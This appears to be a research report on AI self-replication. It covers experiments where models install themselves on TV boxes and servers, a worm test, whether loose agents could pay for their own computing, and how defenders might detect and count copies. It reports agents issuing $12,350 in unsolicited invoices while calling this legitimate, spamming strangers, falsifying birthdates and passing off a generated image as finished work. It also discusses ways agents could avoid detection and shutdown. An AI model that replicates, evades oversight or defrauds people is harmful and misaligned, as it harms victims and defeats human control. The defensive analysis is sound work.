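The researchers first tested whether very cheap hardware could run a useful model. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, they bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each. Each box had only 4 gigabytes of memory, far too little for the 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 they had chosen, so they split the model into small parts. Each box ran one part and passed the result on.

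Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, or roughly a thousand words an hour. Running such a model on $825 worth of TV boxes is remarkable, but 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the study, explains that the researchers, not an agent, had divided the model and installed it.

In another test, the 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B, tried to install a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, on unfamiliar machines. It succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware, which ranged from a small hobbyist computer to a PC with a powerful graphics card.

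Small models also got better at installation when they could leave notes for later copies. Nolan reports that the success rate rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as high as 84 per cent in later ones, with no change to the weights. So a population of agents could improve at copying by passing on what its members had learned. The evolutionary argument about files-only copies would suggest much the same, though evolution relies on chance variation, whereas these models wrote down what had worked.

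### Eight unlocked devices

The test in which an AI worm spread attracted the most criticism. Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud machines behind a firewall to imitate Android devices and put the worm on one. It had to find the others, copy itself to each one and get a model running there. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. In the fifth, it reached seven, according to 量子位. No smaller model completed the process.

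Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that "the experiment was engineered to succeed." Nolan quotes his complaints that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had orders to spread, and that the target machines required no login. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, was more sympathetic and took the study as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what AI can do.

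Kurtzer's objection that the researchers told the models to spread matters little for a deliberate release, because a releaser would do the same. It is a good reply only to people who read the study as evidence that models want to escape.

An agent that gets into a machine with no login has not shown that it can break into a protected one, and Zhou and Freeman accept this. They call their result an upper bound on real-world success, and Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes their statement that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

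Still, devices of this kind are often left unlocked. 量子位 describes a botnet called Kimwolf that infected more than two million devices at its peak, most of them cheap TV boxes and routers. Its makers evidently didn't need a language model to get in. The test's unlocked targets were therefore less artificial than they sound, although we can't tell from the test what share of real devices an agent could enter.

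Another limitation seems more serious. The imitation devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, so it directed the whole operation from a separate server. According to 量子位, it installed a model with 8 billion parameters on the devices. GLM-5.2 therefore never copied itself, and the smaller model was too weak to continue the process alone. Switching off the directing server would have stopped the spread. The result shows that a capable agent can install models across a network of simple devices, which is an important part of replication but not all of it.

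### Will small models catch up by the end of 2026?

For a worm to run on cheap devices, a small model must be able to do what GLM-5.2 did. Zhou and Freeman project that one will be able to by the end of 2026, now less than four weeks away. They call this a rough estimate, and it assumes that small models keep improving at their past rate. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, published at the end of October, Bonifacic (2026) still treated self-replication on such devices as a future development and thought the threat was less new than it seemed.

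Air and colleagues' results give this some support. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B failed to copy itself in all 25 of its runs, while its successor, with the same number of parameters, succeeded in 4 of 31. With so few runs, chance could explain that difference. Qwen3.6-27B is stronger evidence. It is below Zhou and Freeman's 30-billion-parameter limit for small models, and in May it was already breaking into servers and copying itself in a third of its runs.

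Zhou and Freeman found that small models couldn't complete the process, and the results probably differ because of the hardware. Air and colleagues' targets were Linux servers with data-centre GPUs, which is what most instructions for running a model assume. Getting a model to run on an Android device is much less familiar work. The projection therefore concerns less suitable machines, since small models can already spread between machines that suit them.

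Even if a small model matches GLM-5.2 on time, it will only have matched a result from five trials on unlocked devices. GLM-5.2 succeeded in four of them, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 38 to 96 per cent. The small model would also have to run on the hardware it was infecting, and a single computer with 4 gigabytes of memory can hold only a very small model. When Saxton ran a one-billion-parameter model on the 4-gigabyte computer that controls his lights and gave it three devices to operate, it tried to switch on a garage light that doesn't exist. This was one evening's test of one tiny model, but it suggests that model is too unreliable to run a cyberattack.

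A group of 15 boxes can run a much better model, but more slowly. If an agent needed to produce 100,000 tokens to make one copy, it would take about three days at 0.39 tokens a second, and the copy would need another 15 boxes. This fits Zhou and Freeman's estimate that such a population would take days to double, which would at least give defenders some time.

It seems quite likely that small models will soon be good enough to install themselves on cheap devices, whether or not one does so by the end of the year. It is much less certain that one could become a full replicator. The same small model would have to break in, divide itself among several devices, keep the parts working together and direct the next attack, all at about a thousand words an hour. No experiment has tested that combination.

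### Are there enough machines to infect?

The biggest obstacle to a worm that carries its own model may be a shortage of suitable machines. Each machine must be reachable from the agent's network, have a weakness the agent can exploit, and have hardware that can run the model. Air and colleagues also consider such a shortage the biggest obstacle, but their experiment did not test this, because they supplied every target.

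Suppose, for illustration, that one reachable machine in a thousand meets all the conditions, and that an agent succeeds against a third of those. Each copy would then have to examine about 3,000 machines, on average, to produce one more. A conventional worm can do that in moments because it checks for only one or two flaws. An agent that reasoned about every machine would take far too long, so it would need to find promising targets with ordinary software and reason only about those.

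Guan and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's accounts that the company has sold 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, and most of these have enough memory for the model in their worm. But the number sold is a poor guide to how many an attacker could reach. A data-centre GPU costs at least $25,000, so its owner has good reason to notice when someone else is using it.

The Toronto worm eases the GPU shortage because many infected machines can share one GPU. In the test network, 5 of the 33 machines were supposed to have GPUs. Many offices have none, so the worm would have to depend on machines captured elsewhere. Each of the researchers' GPUs could handle only about three to six queries at a time. A worm with many small devices and few GPUs could therefore keep spreading, but its copies would spend more and more time waiting for a GPU.

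Agents running on TV boxes would not need GPUs, but the boxes are a very poor substitute. Zhou and Freeman imagined a botnet of two million TV boxes, the size of Kimwolf. With 15 boxes running each copy of the model, it could run about 133,000 copies. At the speed they measured, those copies would produce some 52,000 tokens a second in total. The researchers' own estimate, according to 量子位, is 80,000, about as much as 40 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs produce. Renting 40 H100s costs $100 to $160 an hour at the prices Air and colleagues quote.

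Hijacking TV boxes makes little sense for someone who mainly wants computing power. Its advantage is that no single company could switch the boxes off, which matters more to a person who wants an agent to keep running after they are gone than to a criminal who wants a profit. Later work has weakened the objection that suitable machines are scarce, but each way around the shortage makes the agent slower or leaves it dependent on a few valuable machines.

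### What each study showed

No agent in these experiments faced a defended network, and this is the objection that has held up best. The table lists the main results and what each study did not test.

| Study | What it showed | What it did not show |
|---|---|---|
| Air and colleagues, May 2026 | Agents can break into a simple server and install a complete model. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself across four machines in one chain. | That agents can find suitable targets by themselves or get past normal defences; how often a chain succeeds |
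| Guan and colleagues, June 2026 | A worm using a one-GPU model can devise attacks on varied machines and spread to 61.8 per cent of a 33-machine network. Given access, it can usually install its model on a GPU machine. | That it can spread while running only on captured GPUs; how it would do against secure machines, active defenders or a divided network |
| Zhou and Freeman, October 2026 | Fifteen cheap TV boxes can run a 26-billion-parameter model slowly. GLM-5.2 can install a smaller model on eight unlocked, simulated devices. | That the agent can break into such devices; that it can copy the model directing it; that a small model can complete the process |

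## Could an agent earn enough to pay for its own computing?

An agent that rents computers doesn't have to break into them, but it has to pay for them every day. Running one copy of a small model costs only a few tens of dollars a day, but no published test from 2026 clearly shows an agent covering all its costs through lawful work without human help.

### The break-even condition

Let *e* be what one copy earns in a day and *c* what it costs to run for a day. The copy can build up savings only if *e* is greater than *c*. If it costs *s* dollars to found another copy, the first one can do so after

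*s* / (*e* − *c*) days.

In May 2026, Air and colleagues estimated that one suitable chip rents for $1 to $2 an hour. At $1.50 an hour, the daily rent, *c*, is $36. Suppose a copy earns $50 a day and a new copy needs $70 to get started, about two days' rent. The first copy saves $14 a day and can start another after five days. If every copy did equally well, the population would double every five days, and one agent would become about a thousand in 50 days.

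A small fall in earnings can greatly slow an agent's reproduction or stop it. An agent that earns $40 a day takes 17.5 days to found a copy, and one that earns $37 takes 70. At $36 the agent survives but never reproduces. At $30 it loses $6 a day and uses up savings of $70 in under 12 days.

An agent could also run out of money because its income is irregular. If it has a one-in-four chance each day of completing a $200 job, it averages $50 a day. But there is a 56 per cent chance that it earns nothing in the first two days, which would use up a starting balance of $70. With $360 it could last ten days without income, and the chance of earning nothing in that time is about 6 per cent.

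The price of $1 to $2 an hour now looks low. For Nvidia's H100, a widely rented data-centre chip, SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a market price of $2.82 an hour. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) cites a median of $3.39. The lowest June prices in *Cheapest H100 rental per hour* (2026) were $1.90 for an ordinary rental and $0.95 for one that the owner could interrupt. The comparison isn't exact, because the models that Air and colleagues ran for $1 to $2 apparently didn't need an H100. The table keeps *e* at $50 and *s* at $70.

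| Price per hour | Cost per day (*c*) | Saved per day | Time to found a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.95 | $22.80 | $27.20 | 2.6 days |
| $1.50 | $36.00 | $14.00 | 5 days |
| $1.90 | $45.60 | $4.40 | 16 days |
| $2.82 | $67.68 | −$17.68 | Never |
| $3.39 | $81.36 | −$31.36 | Never |

Having the money doesn't guarantee a machine, either. SemiAnalysis lists H100s rented without a long contract as sold out from February to April 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of one-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour per chip in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Customers typically pay a quarter of such a contract in advance, or about $5,100 for one chip, which an agent with $70 can't afford.

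A files-only copy pays a model provider instead of renting a chip, and its costs depend heavily on the model. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites a cost of about a dollar an hour for MiniMax-M2.5, while in one test described below, agents using leading models cost an average of $133 a day each.

### Paid freelance work

The best evidence on freelance work comes from the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 projects, such as animations, floor plans and data analysis, that professionals on the freelancing site Upwork had already completed. Human evaluators compare an agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project was worth $200 and the mean $632.60.

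The best agent completed 2.5 per cent of the projects acceptably when the test first came out. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5.

These scores allow a rough estimate of income. If clients paid only for acceptable work, and Fable 5 did equally well on cheap and expensive projects, it would earn an average of 0.158 × $632.60, or about $100, per attempt. The researchers let it spend up to $150 per project. The same calculation gives about $53 for Opus 4.8, which could spend up to $50. Many attempts cost less than the limit, so the best agents may already be close to breaking even by this estimate.

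Real freelancing would be harder than the test. The agents in the test were given jobs, but a loose agent would have to compete for them against people with years of good reviews. The test also leaves out work that requires talking to the client. At Fable 5's success rate, about five clients in six would be dissatisfied, and the agent might soon lose its account.

An agent could protect its reputation by handing in only its good work, but agents aren't good at telling which work is good. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge from a leading agent, which accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom instead of rendering its crude 3D model.

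Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in these benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that an agent could do a whole job. The published scores also don't include any open-weight model, which an agent would need to copy itself in full.

### Fifteen businesses, fifteen losses

An agent that runs its own business doesn't need an employer. Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by putting them in charge of businesses, published the results of its largest such test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, on 5 December 2026. The results list 15 small online businesses that three leading models invented and ran, all of which lost money.

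In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business started with $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and a way to take payments. Faisal reports total revenue of $825.91 from 12 sales and a total loss of $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models.

Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the sales. Its five businesses took in about $43 a day each, more than the $36 in the example. But it spent about $2.45 for every dollar of sales, including heavy spending on advertising. Its shop for same-day funeral programmes took in $338 and lost $503.

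All 12 sales came through Google's advertising service. About 1.7 per cent of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people. At 4 per cent, with the same spending, Fable's revenue would have been about $1,640 and its costs about $1,710, so it would have nearly broken even, not counting the cost of computing.

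GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89 per business, because it spent little and sold nothing. Three days is a very short time for a new business, and some of these might have become profitable later. But a loose agent with little money might not have any longer than that.

Andon Labs did not allow its agents to contact strangers uninvited. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test without that rule, in which seven agents each got $300, an unlocked computer and 72 hours to make money. They sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing from customers. They spent about $2,800 on inference, an average of $133 a day each, even though almost all of them chose to sleep most of the time.

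Starting with an existing business didn't help much in an earlier test by the same company. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports that the model took over a phone app with 61 users and worked on it for 24 hours. It gained five users and no new revenue, and lost $447.

The evidence from longer experiments is mixed. Andon Labs reported in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. A year after Andon's first office vending machine, co-founder Lukas Petersson was much more positive about how well an agent ran it, telling Fortune (2026), "I don't actually think humans can do much better."

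Andon's shop in San Francisco has done worse. An agent called Luna manages it, and human clerks do the physical work. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found the shop empty on a weekday afternoon in September. Luna had started with $100,000 and had $60,000 left, and the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the model.

### Why agents do better in simulations

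Agents can make thousands of dollars in simulated businesses. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515, and GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Zhou and Freeman used in their worm test, finished with $8,314. GLM-5.2 gained only about $21 a day, which wouldn't have covered the $36, even though the game is designed around a viable business.

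CEO-Bench, a test from Princeton University, simulates running a start-up with $1 million for 500 days. 金融界's *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026) reports that most models ended with less money than they started with, but Claude Fable 5 finished its best run with $47 million. A few months later, Claude Fable 5's successor lost an average of $203 per business in Andon's test with real businesses.

The two tests differ in length and in many other ways, but part of the gap in results probably comes from how customers behave. Simulated customers want the product and respond to price and quality in regular ways. In the real tests, agents could build a website and set up payments in a day but struggled to get anyone to buy. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents attracted a total of 11 genuine visitors.

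### Would crime pay better?

*Self-Sovereign Agent* argues that an agent rewarded for steady income may discover that illegal work pays much better than legal work, even if its designer never intended this. Bottleneck Labs saw something like the beginning of this within three days. An agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 was trying to sell reports on the quality of people's software. When email services limited its messages, it sent strangers 50 invoices, totalling $12,350, for work they hadn't ordered. In its recorded reasoning, the agent considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that the invoices were a legitimate form of selling.

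The researchers stopped the run and cancelled the invoices, so nobody knows how many recipients would have paid. The average invoice was for $247, so one payment would have covered nearly a week of computing at $36 a day. This suggests that a fraud could keep one small agent running even if it rarely succeeded.

There are no good public figures for what agents earn from crime, but the takings of past worms give a sense of scale. WannaCry earned little for a state operation, but its takings would pay for one copy of an agent at $36 a day for more than ten years, or for a hundred copies for more than a month. An agent has no wages to pay, so it can keep running on less income than a gang would accept. If it also steals its computing, *c* falls close to zero.

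Crime is risky for an agent, because victims complain and companies close accounts. One of Bottleneck Labs' agents sent so much unwanted mail to job seekers that a recipient started a public discussion about it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* expects training in legal and ethical limits to make a drift into crime less likely, but not impossible. Someone who releases an agent that runs on an open-weight model can remove that training first.

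### Why copies lower each other's income

The doubling calculation assumes that the thousandth copy earns as much as the first. This is unlikely if the copies do the same work. Suppose customers spend $3,600 a day on what these agents sell. With 72 copies, each earns $50 a day and can start another in five days. With 90 copies, each earns $40 and needs 17.5 days. With 100 copies, each earns $36, which only covers its own running costs, so growth stops.

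The limit could come sooner because rivals cut prices. Andon Labs reports price wars in a version of its vending simulation where several agents run machines at the same location. Copies that advertised would also bid against one another for the same ad space, which would raise their costs.

Competition from other people's agents may matter more. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so if a loose agent makes a good profit selling translations, for example, a business could use the same model to sell them for less, and customers could run it themselves. Prices would then tend to fall towards the cost of computing, so even a single copy could save little. *Self-Sovereign Agent* predicts that agents will push down wages for human freelancers in this way, especially in junior and mid-level remote programming, and the same pressure would reduce the agents' own earnings.

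Copies of an agent could partly avoid competing with each other by doing different work. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites a person who reported that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about $29 a day. A second copy posting to the same site might earn much less, but a copy that did bookkeeping instead would not compete with the first. Because the total market for online work is very large, a population of agents that can find new kinds of work could probably grow much larger than one whose members all repeat what worked for the first.

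### From paid tool to self-supporting system

*Self-Sovereign Agent* describes four levels of independence and what could stop an agent at each one. At the first level, a sponsor provides the accounts and money, and can end the agent by withdrawing them. At the second, the agent's expected income covers all its running costs, including inference, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. It no longer needs a sponsor's money, but it still runs on a particular host or account, and closing that account can stop it no matter how much money it has.

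An agent reaches the third level when it can buy new machines and move its memory, instructions and keys to them. The population then persists if new copies appear faster than existing ones are removed. At the fourth level, the agent also updates its own methods and software as markets and rules change, testing each update and reversing those that fail.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* argues that the necessary technology already exists in separate pieces and that such agents are a near-term possibility. It also identifies four unsolved problems:

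- tests of earning power mostly use single, isolated tasks, and don't show that an agent can support itself continuously in a real market;
- online platforms try to detect and ban automated accounts;
- strangers can trick an agent into giving away money or secrets;
- an agent that keeps revising its methods may learn the wrong lesson from a short run of luck and get worse.

Andon Labs and Bottleneck Labs have since run tests that begin to fill the first gap, and their results suggest that agents haven't reached the second level by lawful means. The third problem has already ruined one agent, an AI-run vending machine that Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded to give away its entire stock. A loose agent would have nobody to replace its losses, and people much more determined than the reporters would try to take its money.

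### Accounts, payments and identity

Even a profitable agent has to receive its income and spend it. In RepliBench's 2025 tests, models did well with cloud companies' websites and cryptocurrency but failed the identity check. Opening a cloud account included simulated checks by email and text message. The AI Security Institute found that, in another task, models had some success persuading simulated people to hand over money.

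The identity check required a photograph of a person and a matching picture of an invented identity card, and most of the cards were crude drawings. The Institute expected scores to rise substantially because image generators had improved since the test, so this failure is weak evidence about what models can do at the end of 2026. But the simulated check was simple, and a bank's may be much stricter.

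Cryptocurrency avoids some of these checks, because whoever holds a wallet's keys controls the money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* notes that some sellers of inference and cloud computing accept it. Earning it is harder than spending it, because ordinary customers pay by card and find businesses through companies such as Google. An agent that uses only cryptocurrency therefore has far fewer people to sell to. That may be one reason the agents people have launched depended so much on memecoins and gifts.

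The real business tests mostly removed this obstacle by supplying bank accounts, but the models still met smaller versions of it. Faisal reports that Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented dates of birth on sign-up forms. Fable 5.2 refused to do this, calling it "a false statement about identity". GPT-6.2 Astra wouldn't accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business, and asked for human help 21 times. A released agent that behaved like Astra would be left waiting, because no one would answer its requests.

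### A company with no people in it

An agent that can't open an account as a person might do so through a company. Some American legal scholars argue that the law already allows this. The founders of a limited liability company (LLC) set most of its rules in an agreement they write. A founder could use that agreement to commit the company to do whatever a program decides, and then give up membership. The company could still own money and sign contracts, including one for cloud computing, and no court would have to recognise the program as a person.

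Critics point out that, under a model act that many states have followed, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Supporters answer that two LLCs could own each other, so each would always have a member. A court might not accept this, since it would defeat the obvious purpose of the rule.

A company's right to exist doesn't oblige anyone to do business with it. Cloud providers could refuse to serve a company that software controls, particularly if a government was investigating it as a threat. Banks commonly ask which people own or control a company before opening an account. Registration also gives the authorities a legal entity to sue and assets to freeze, so an agent trying to avoid shutdown might be safer without a company.

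*Self-Sovereign Agent* considers whether the law should give such agents a limited legal identity. A court could then fine an agent or order it to stop, and the law could require it to carry insurance. But people could also release an agent and leave it to take the blame. The proposed answer is to make the agent's money available for compensation while also holding liable the people who launched it or knowingly helped it.

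### What the launcher can supply

Many of these obstacles are much lower at the start of a deliberate release, because the launcher can open the bank and cloud accounts, pass the identity checks, register a company and provide the first money. If an agent earns nothing, $1,000 keeps one copy running for about 28 days at $36 a day, or 15 days at the H100 price of $2.82 an hour. A million dollars would keep a hundred copies running for about nine months at $36 a day each. A rich or determined launcher could therefore cause trouble for a long time even if the agents never earned anything.

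Starting money alone can't sustain growth, because every new copy adds to the daily cost. The copies also need accounts. If they all share the launcher's accounts, one company can cut off many of them at once. If each copy opens its own, it has to pass the identity checks without the launcher's help.

The launcher's help also creates evidence. A bank that checked the launcher's identity has their name, and a cloud company has a record of who paid for the first server and when. The launcher could try to hide their identity with cryptocurrency or another person's documents, but would then lose much of the advantage of having a human open the accounts.

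## How would a loose agent be found?

Every copy of a loose agent leaves signs, but no single company or person can see all of them, and some copies may run where nobody is looking. Who can see a copy's signs depends on whether it carries its own model and whether it rents or steals its computer.

| Observer | What they can see | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Every request from a files-only copy, and the account that pays for it | Full copies, which send the provider nothing |
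| Cloud company | The customer, their payments and how hard the chips are working | What the machine is for; copies on hijacked machines elsewhere |
| Network owner | Large transfers, scanning and new inference programs | Everything outside the network |
| Bank or cryptocurrency exchange | Money coming in and going out | Copies that steal their computing |
| Home user | Perhaps a slow device | Almost everything |

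The model provider is best placed to detect a files-only copy. In September 2025 Anthropic caught a group using its Claude Code agent to attack about 30 organisations, and believed the group was working for the Chinese state. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, report that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. They argue that the attackers were easier to catch because they relied on one company. Another campaign, against the Mexican government, used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither company could see all of it.

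A provider can also overlook evidence in its own records. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the real internet during security tests, and found three incidents. The scan missed a fourth, from January, because it left out some relevant transcripts. Anthropic found that incident in August and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It had a fair idea of where to look because these were mostly its own tests, but it would know much less about a stranger's agent among millions of paying customers.

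Cloud companies have a different problem. A full copy of a loose agent can look like a good customer if it rents a GPU, keeps it busy and pays on time.

### Copying in an hour, detection in two weeks

On a company's own network, a full copy is harder to hide. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual GPU use, new inference programs and network scanning as signs that defenders could look for. They also give four reasons why defenders might not catch the agent in time:

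- the agents in their experiments transferred the weights in several different ways, and sometimes downloaded them from a public site instead;
- the agents set up each copy differently, so defenders can't search for one fixed pattern of files and settings;
- organisations that work with AI routinely move large models and start inference programs;
- making a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, while the median time to detect an intrusion is 10 days.

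The 10 days came from a 2024 report by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to intruders who stay hidden for long periods, often on equipment at the edge of a network. The median for espionage was 122 days.

An agent making one copy at a time at that pace could produce 336 to 672 copies in 14 days, even if none of the copies reproduced. It would need a suitable machine for each copy, and there may not be that many within its reach.

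The comparison is also a little unfair to defenders. The median describes how long one victim takes to notice one intrusion, but a worm that spreads widely has many victims, and any of them might raise the alarm. Suppose that each victim has the same chance of noticing on any given day, and that half of them notice within 14 days. The chance that a particular victim notices on the first day is only about 5 per cent. If the agent is inside 100 unconnected organisations, the chance that at least one notices on the first day is

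1 − (1/2)^(100/14) ≈ 99 per cent.

The first organisation could therefore find its copy within hours, but the other 99 would still have to find theirs. The calculation may be too optimistic because Mandiant's median leaves out intrusions that nobody discovered.

The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half its test network, which would have given defenders more time, though Guan and colleagues expect this time to shrink as models and chips improve. Even at that pace, a company that took 14 days to notice the worm would have found it on most of its machines.

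### How conspicuous is a model?

Sceptics reply that a full copy is too large to go unnoticed. Air and colleagues' largest model is 119 gigabytes. Transferring it within an hour takes an average of 0.26 gigabits a second, about a quarter of a one-gigabit office connection, and transferring it in half an hour takes about half. A company that measures its traffic could hardly miss this at an ordinary office. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and thought the results might look much less frightening with "even a medium level of monitoring".

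O'Reilly is probably right about well-run company networks, but many machines have no monitoring at all. Few households can check what a TV box is sending, and few people would be suspicious if a cheap one ran slowly. If the agent rents its own server, there is no other user who might notice something odd. Even large companies can't monitor everything. Kutscher reports that spies target routers and the devices that handle remote connections because these usually can't run standard security software. Such devices couldn't hold a 119-gigabyte model, but they could hold the rest of an agent and send its queries to a model elsewhere.

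### Noticing an intrusion

Finding a loose agent on hijacked machines involves noticing a break-in, recognising that an agent did it, and working out how many copies exist. Defenders have by far the most practice at noticing break-ins. In 2025, according to Kutscher, 52 per cent of victims found the first evidence themselves, up from 43 per cent in 2024. The rest learned of it from someone outside.

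An agent whose attacks often fail gives defenders more chances to detect it. The Toronto worm made about 64 attacks in each run, most of which failed. If each attack had an independent 2 per cent chance of raising an alarm that somebody acted on, the chance of at least one such alarm would be 73 per cent. At 5 per cent, it would be 96 per cent. Real attacks aren't fully independent, since a monitoring system that misses one may miss all the similar ones. Still, Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite modelling that suggests modest improvements in detection can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success.

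The Toronto worm also did things that security teams already know how to look for. It made regular connections to unusual network ports, added its own login keys to the machines it took over, and tried the same stolen passwords on one machine after another. But the worm wasn't trying to hide, and Guan and colleagues warn that someone else could use the same reasoning ability to avoid detection.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented real case. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, days after the attack ended, describes an intrusion that an AI agent system carried out from start to finish. According to SecurityBrief UK, the company uses language models to sort its security alerts, and connections between several alerts revealed the break-in.

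The company later published a technical timeline of the attack. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the consultancy noze, alerts went off during the attack, but nobody connected them or treated them as urgent enough while it was still going on.

Hugging Face then needed AI to help reconstruct about 17,600 actions, far too many to do by hand. The commercial models it tried refused to analyse the attack code because their safety filters treated studying an attack like launching one, so the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead. Safety filters may therefore slow down the people trying to find an agent, even though whoever releases it can avoid them by choosing an open model.

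### Is it an agent or a person?

Agents and people can use the same programs to break into a computer, so a defender may not be able to tell from the attack which is responsible. This is easier to study with a *honeypot*, a decoy server that exists only to attract attackers. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use one, so almost any visit is suspicious, and the defender can design it to test whether the visitor is an agent or a person.

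Palisade, the group behind Air and colleagues' experiments, has run such a decoy since 2024. The decoy displays text containing hidden instructions that a language model may follow but an ordinary program will ignore. It also measures how quickly the visitor replies, since agents respond much faster than people. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that by early 2026 the decoy had recorded more than 21 million connection attempts and identified 14 possible agents, only three of which passed both tests.

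Those numbers suggest that fully autonomous attackers were rare at the time, but they don't show how rare. One ordinary program can make thousands of attempts, so three in 21 million is not the share of attackers that were agents. The decoy also mostly attracted opportunistic attacks on low-value targets. The count predates the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the British authorities reported in the autumn.

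Hidden instructions have become less useful as models have learned to reject them. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, found them unreliable against leading models, and an agent that detects one can immediately identify the trap. Their own decoys offer something an attacker would want, such as access keys for electrical substations, but first require ordinary-looking paperwork in which the agent must name the model it is running on and write short explanations of the work it is supposedly doing.

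In 89 per cent of runs the agent gave its model's real name at least once, although in 32 per cent it gave at least one false name, often that of a retired model. When an agent gave no believable name, the researchers compared its writing with samples from known models, which differ in their wording and in the details they include. The combined method picked the right model out of 15 in 90 to 92 per cent of runs on two of the decoys, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing.

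Pasquini and colleagues could also identify the harness from clues such as how long it waited for a slow reply, and they picked the right one out of four in 92 per cent of runs. When they told agents to give a false name, the stated names became unreliable, but the agents' writing still helped to identify the model.

These results come from laboratory tests in which the possible candidates were known in advance. Someone who retrains an open model may change how it writes, and a harness built for one release won't be on any list of candidates. Identifying the model also does little to identify who launched the agent, since anyone can download Qwen.

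An agent must also find the decoy and mistake it for a real target. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an attacking agent recognised 97 per cent of open-source decoys when it had advice on what to look for, compared with 19 per cent without. Better decoys may restore some of the defenders' advantage. In *Honeyval*, a test of decoy websites published in 2026, sites run by a language model largely fooled the attacking agents and kept most of them busy for longer than sites that followed fixed rules.

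Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest putting decoys near the things a loose agent would need, such as GPU clusters, cloud passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. This seems a good idea, because an agent has to look for resources whatever its goal is. Decoys wouldn't catch an agent that pays for everything honestly.

Even a successful decoy may not show whether the agent is loose. Long pauses before important decisions could mean that a person is checking the agent's work, but a lack of pauses doesn't prove that nobody is in charge. Mittelsteadt and colleagues say that telling a loose agent from one under human control is an unsolved problem.

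They also propose *agent identifiers*, digital credentials that legitimate agents would present when they connect to critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. Someone releasing an agent illegally would be unlikely to apply for one, but once most legitimate agents carried identifiers, defenders could concentrate on those that didn't. An agent could still pass itself off as a person. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study in which 6 of 30 non-malicious agents already imitated human web traffic.

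### Counting the copies

An investigator who finds one copy still knows little about how many others exist. In the OpenAI incident, investigators could put the number of agents at about 1,200 because OpenAI had started them all and kept records. Even so, three researchers spent a total of six days at the company's offices to understand what the agents had done, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hugging Face, the affected company, had a long list of actions that could have come from a few busy agents or from hundreds that each ran briefly.

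A provider could count the accounts that files-only copies use, but several copies may share one account, and one copy may have several. Full copies have no central record at all. Defenders would have to estimate their number from a sample, perhaps with a method that ecologists use for wild animals. Suppose one set of decoys attracts 100 different copies, a second set attracts 80, and 10 copies visit both. One in eight of the second group also appeared in the first, so if the decoys attract copies at random, the first group is about an eighth of the population. The estimate is

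100 × 80 / 10 = 800 copies.

The method works only if defenders can recognise the same copy twice. Identifying the model isn't enough, because all the copies may share it. The varied setups that make copies hard to detect could help defenders tell them apart. The estimate would still be too low if some copies never approached a decoy, and it would soon be out of date if the population were growing fast.

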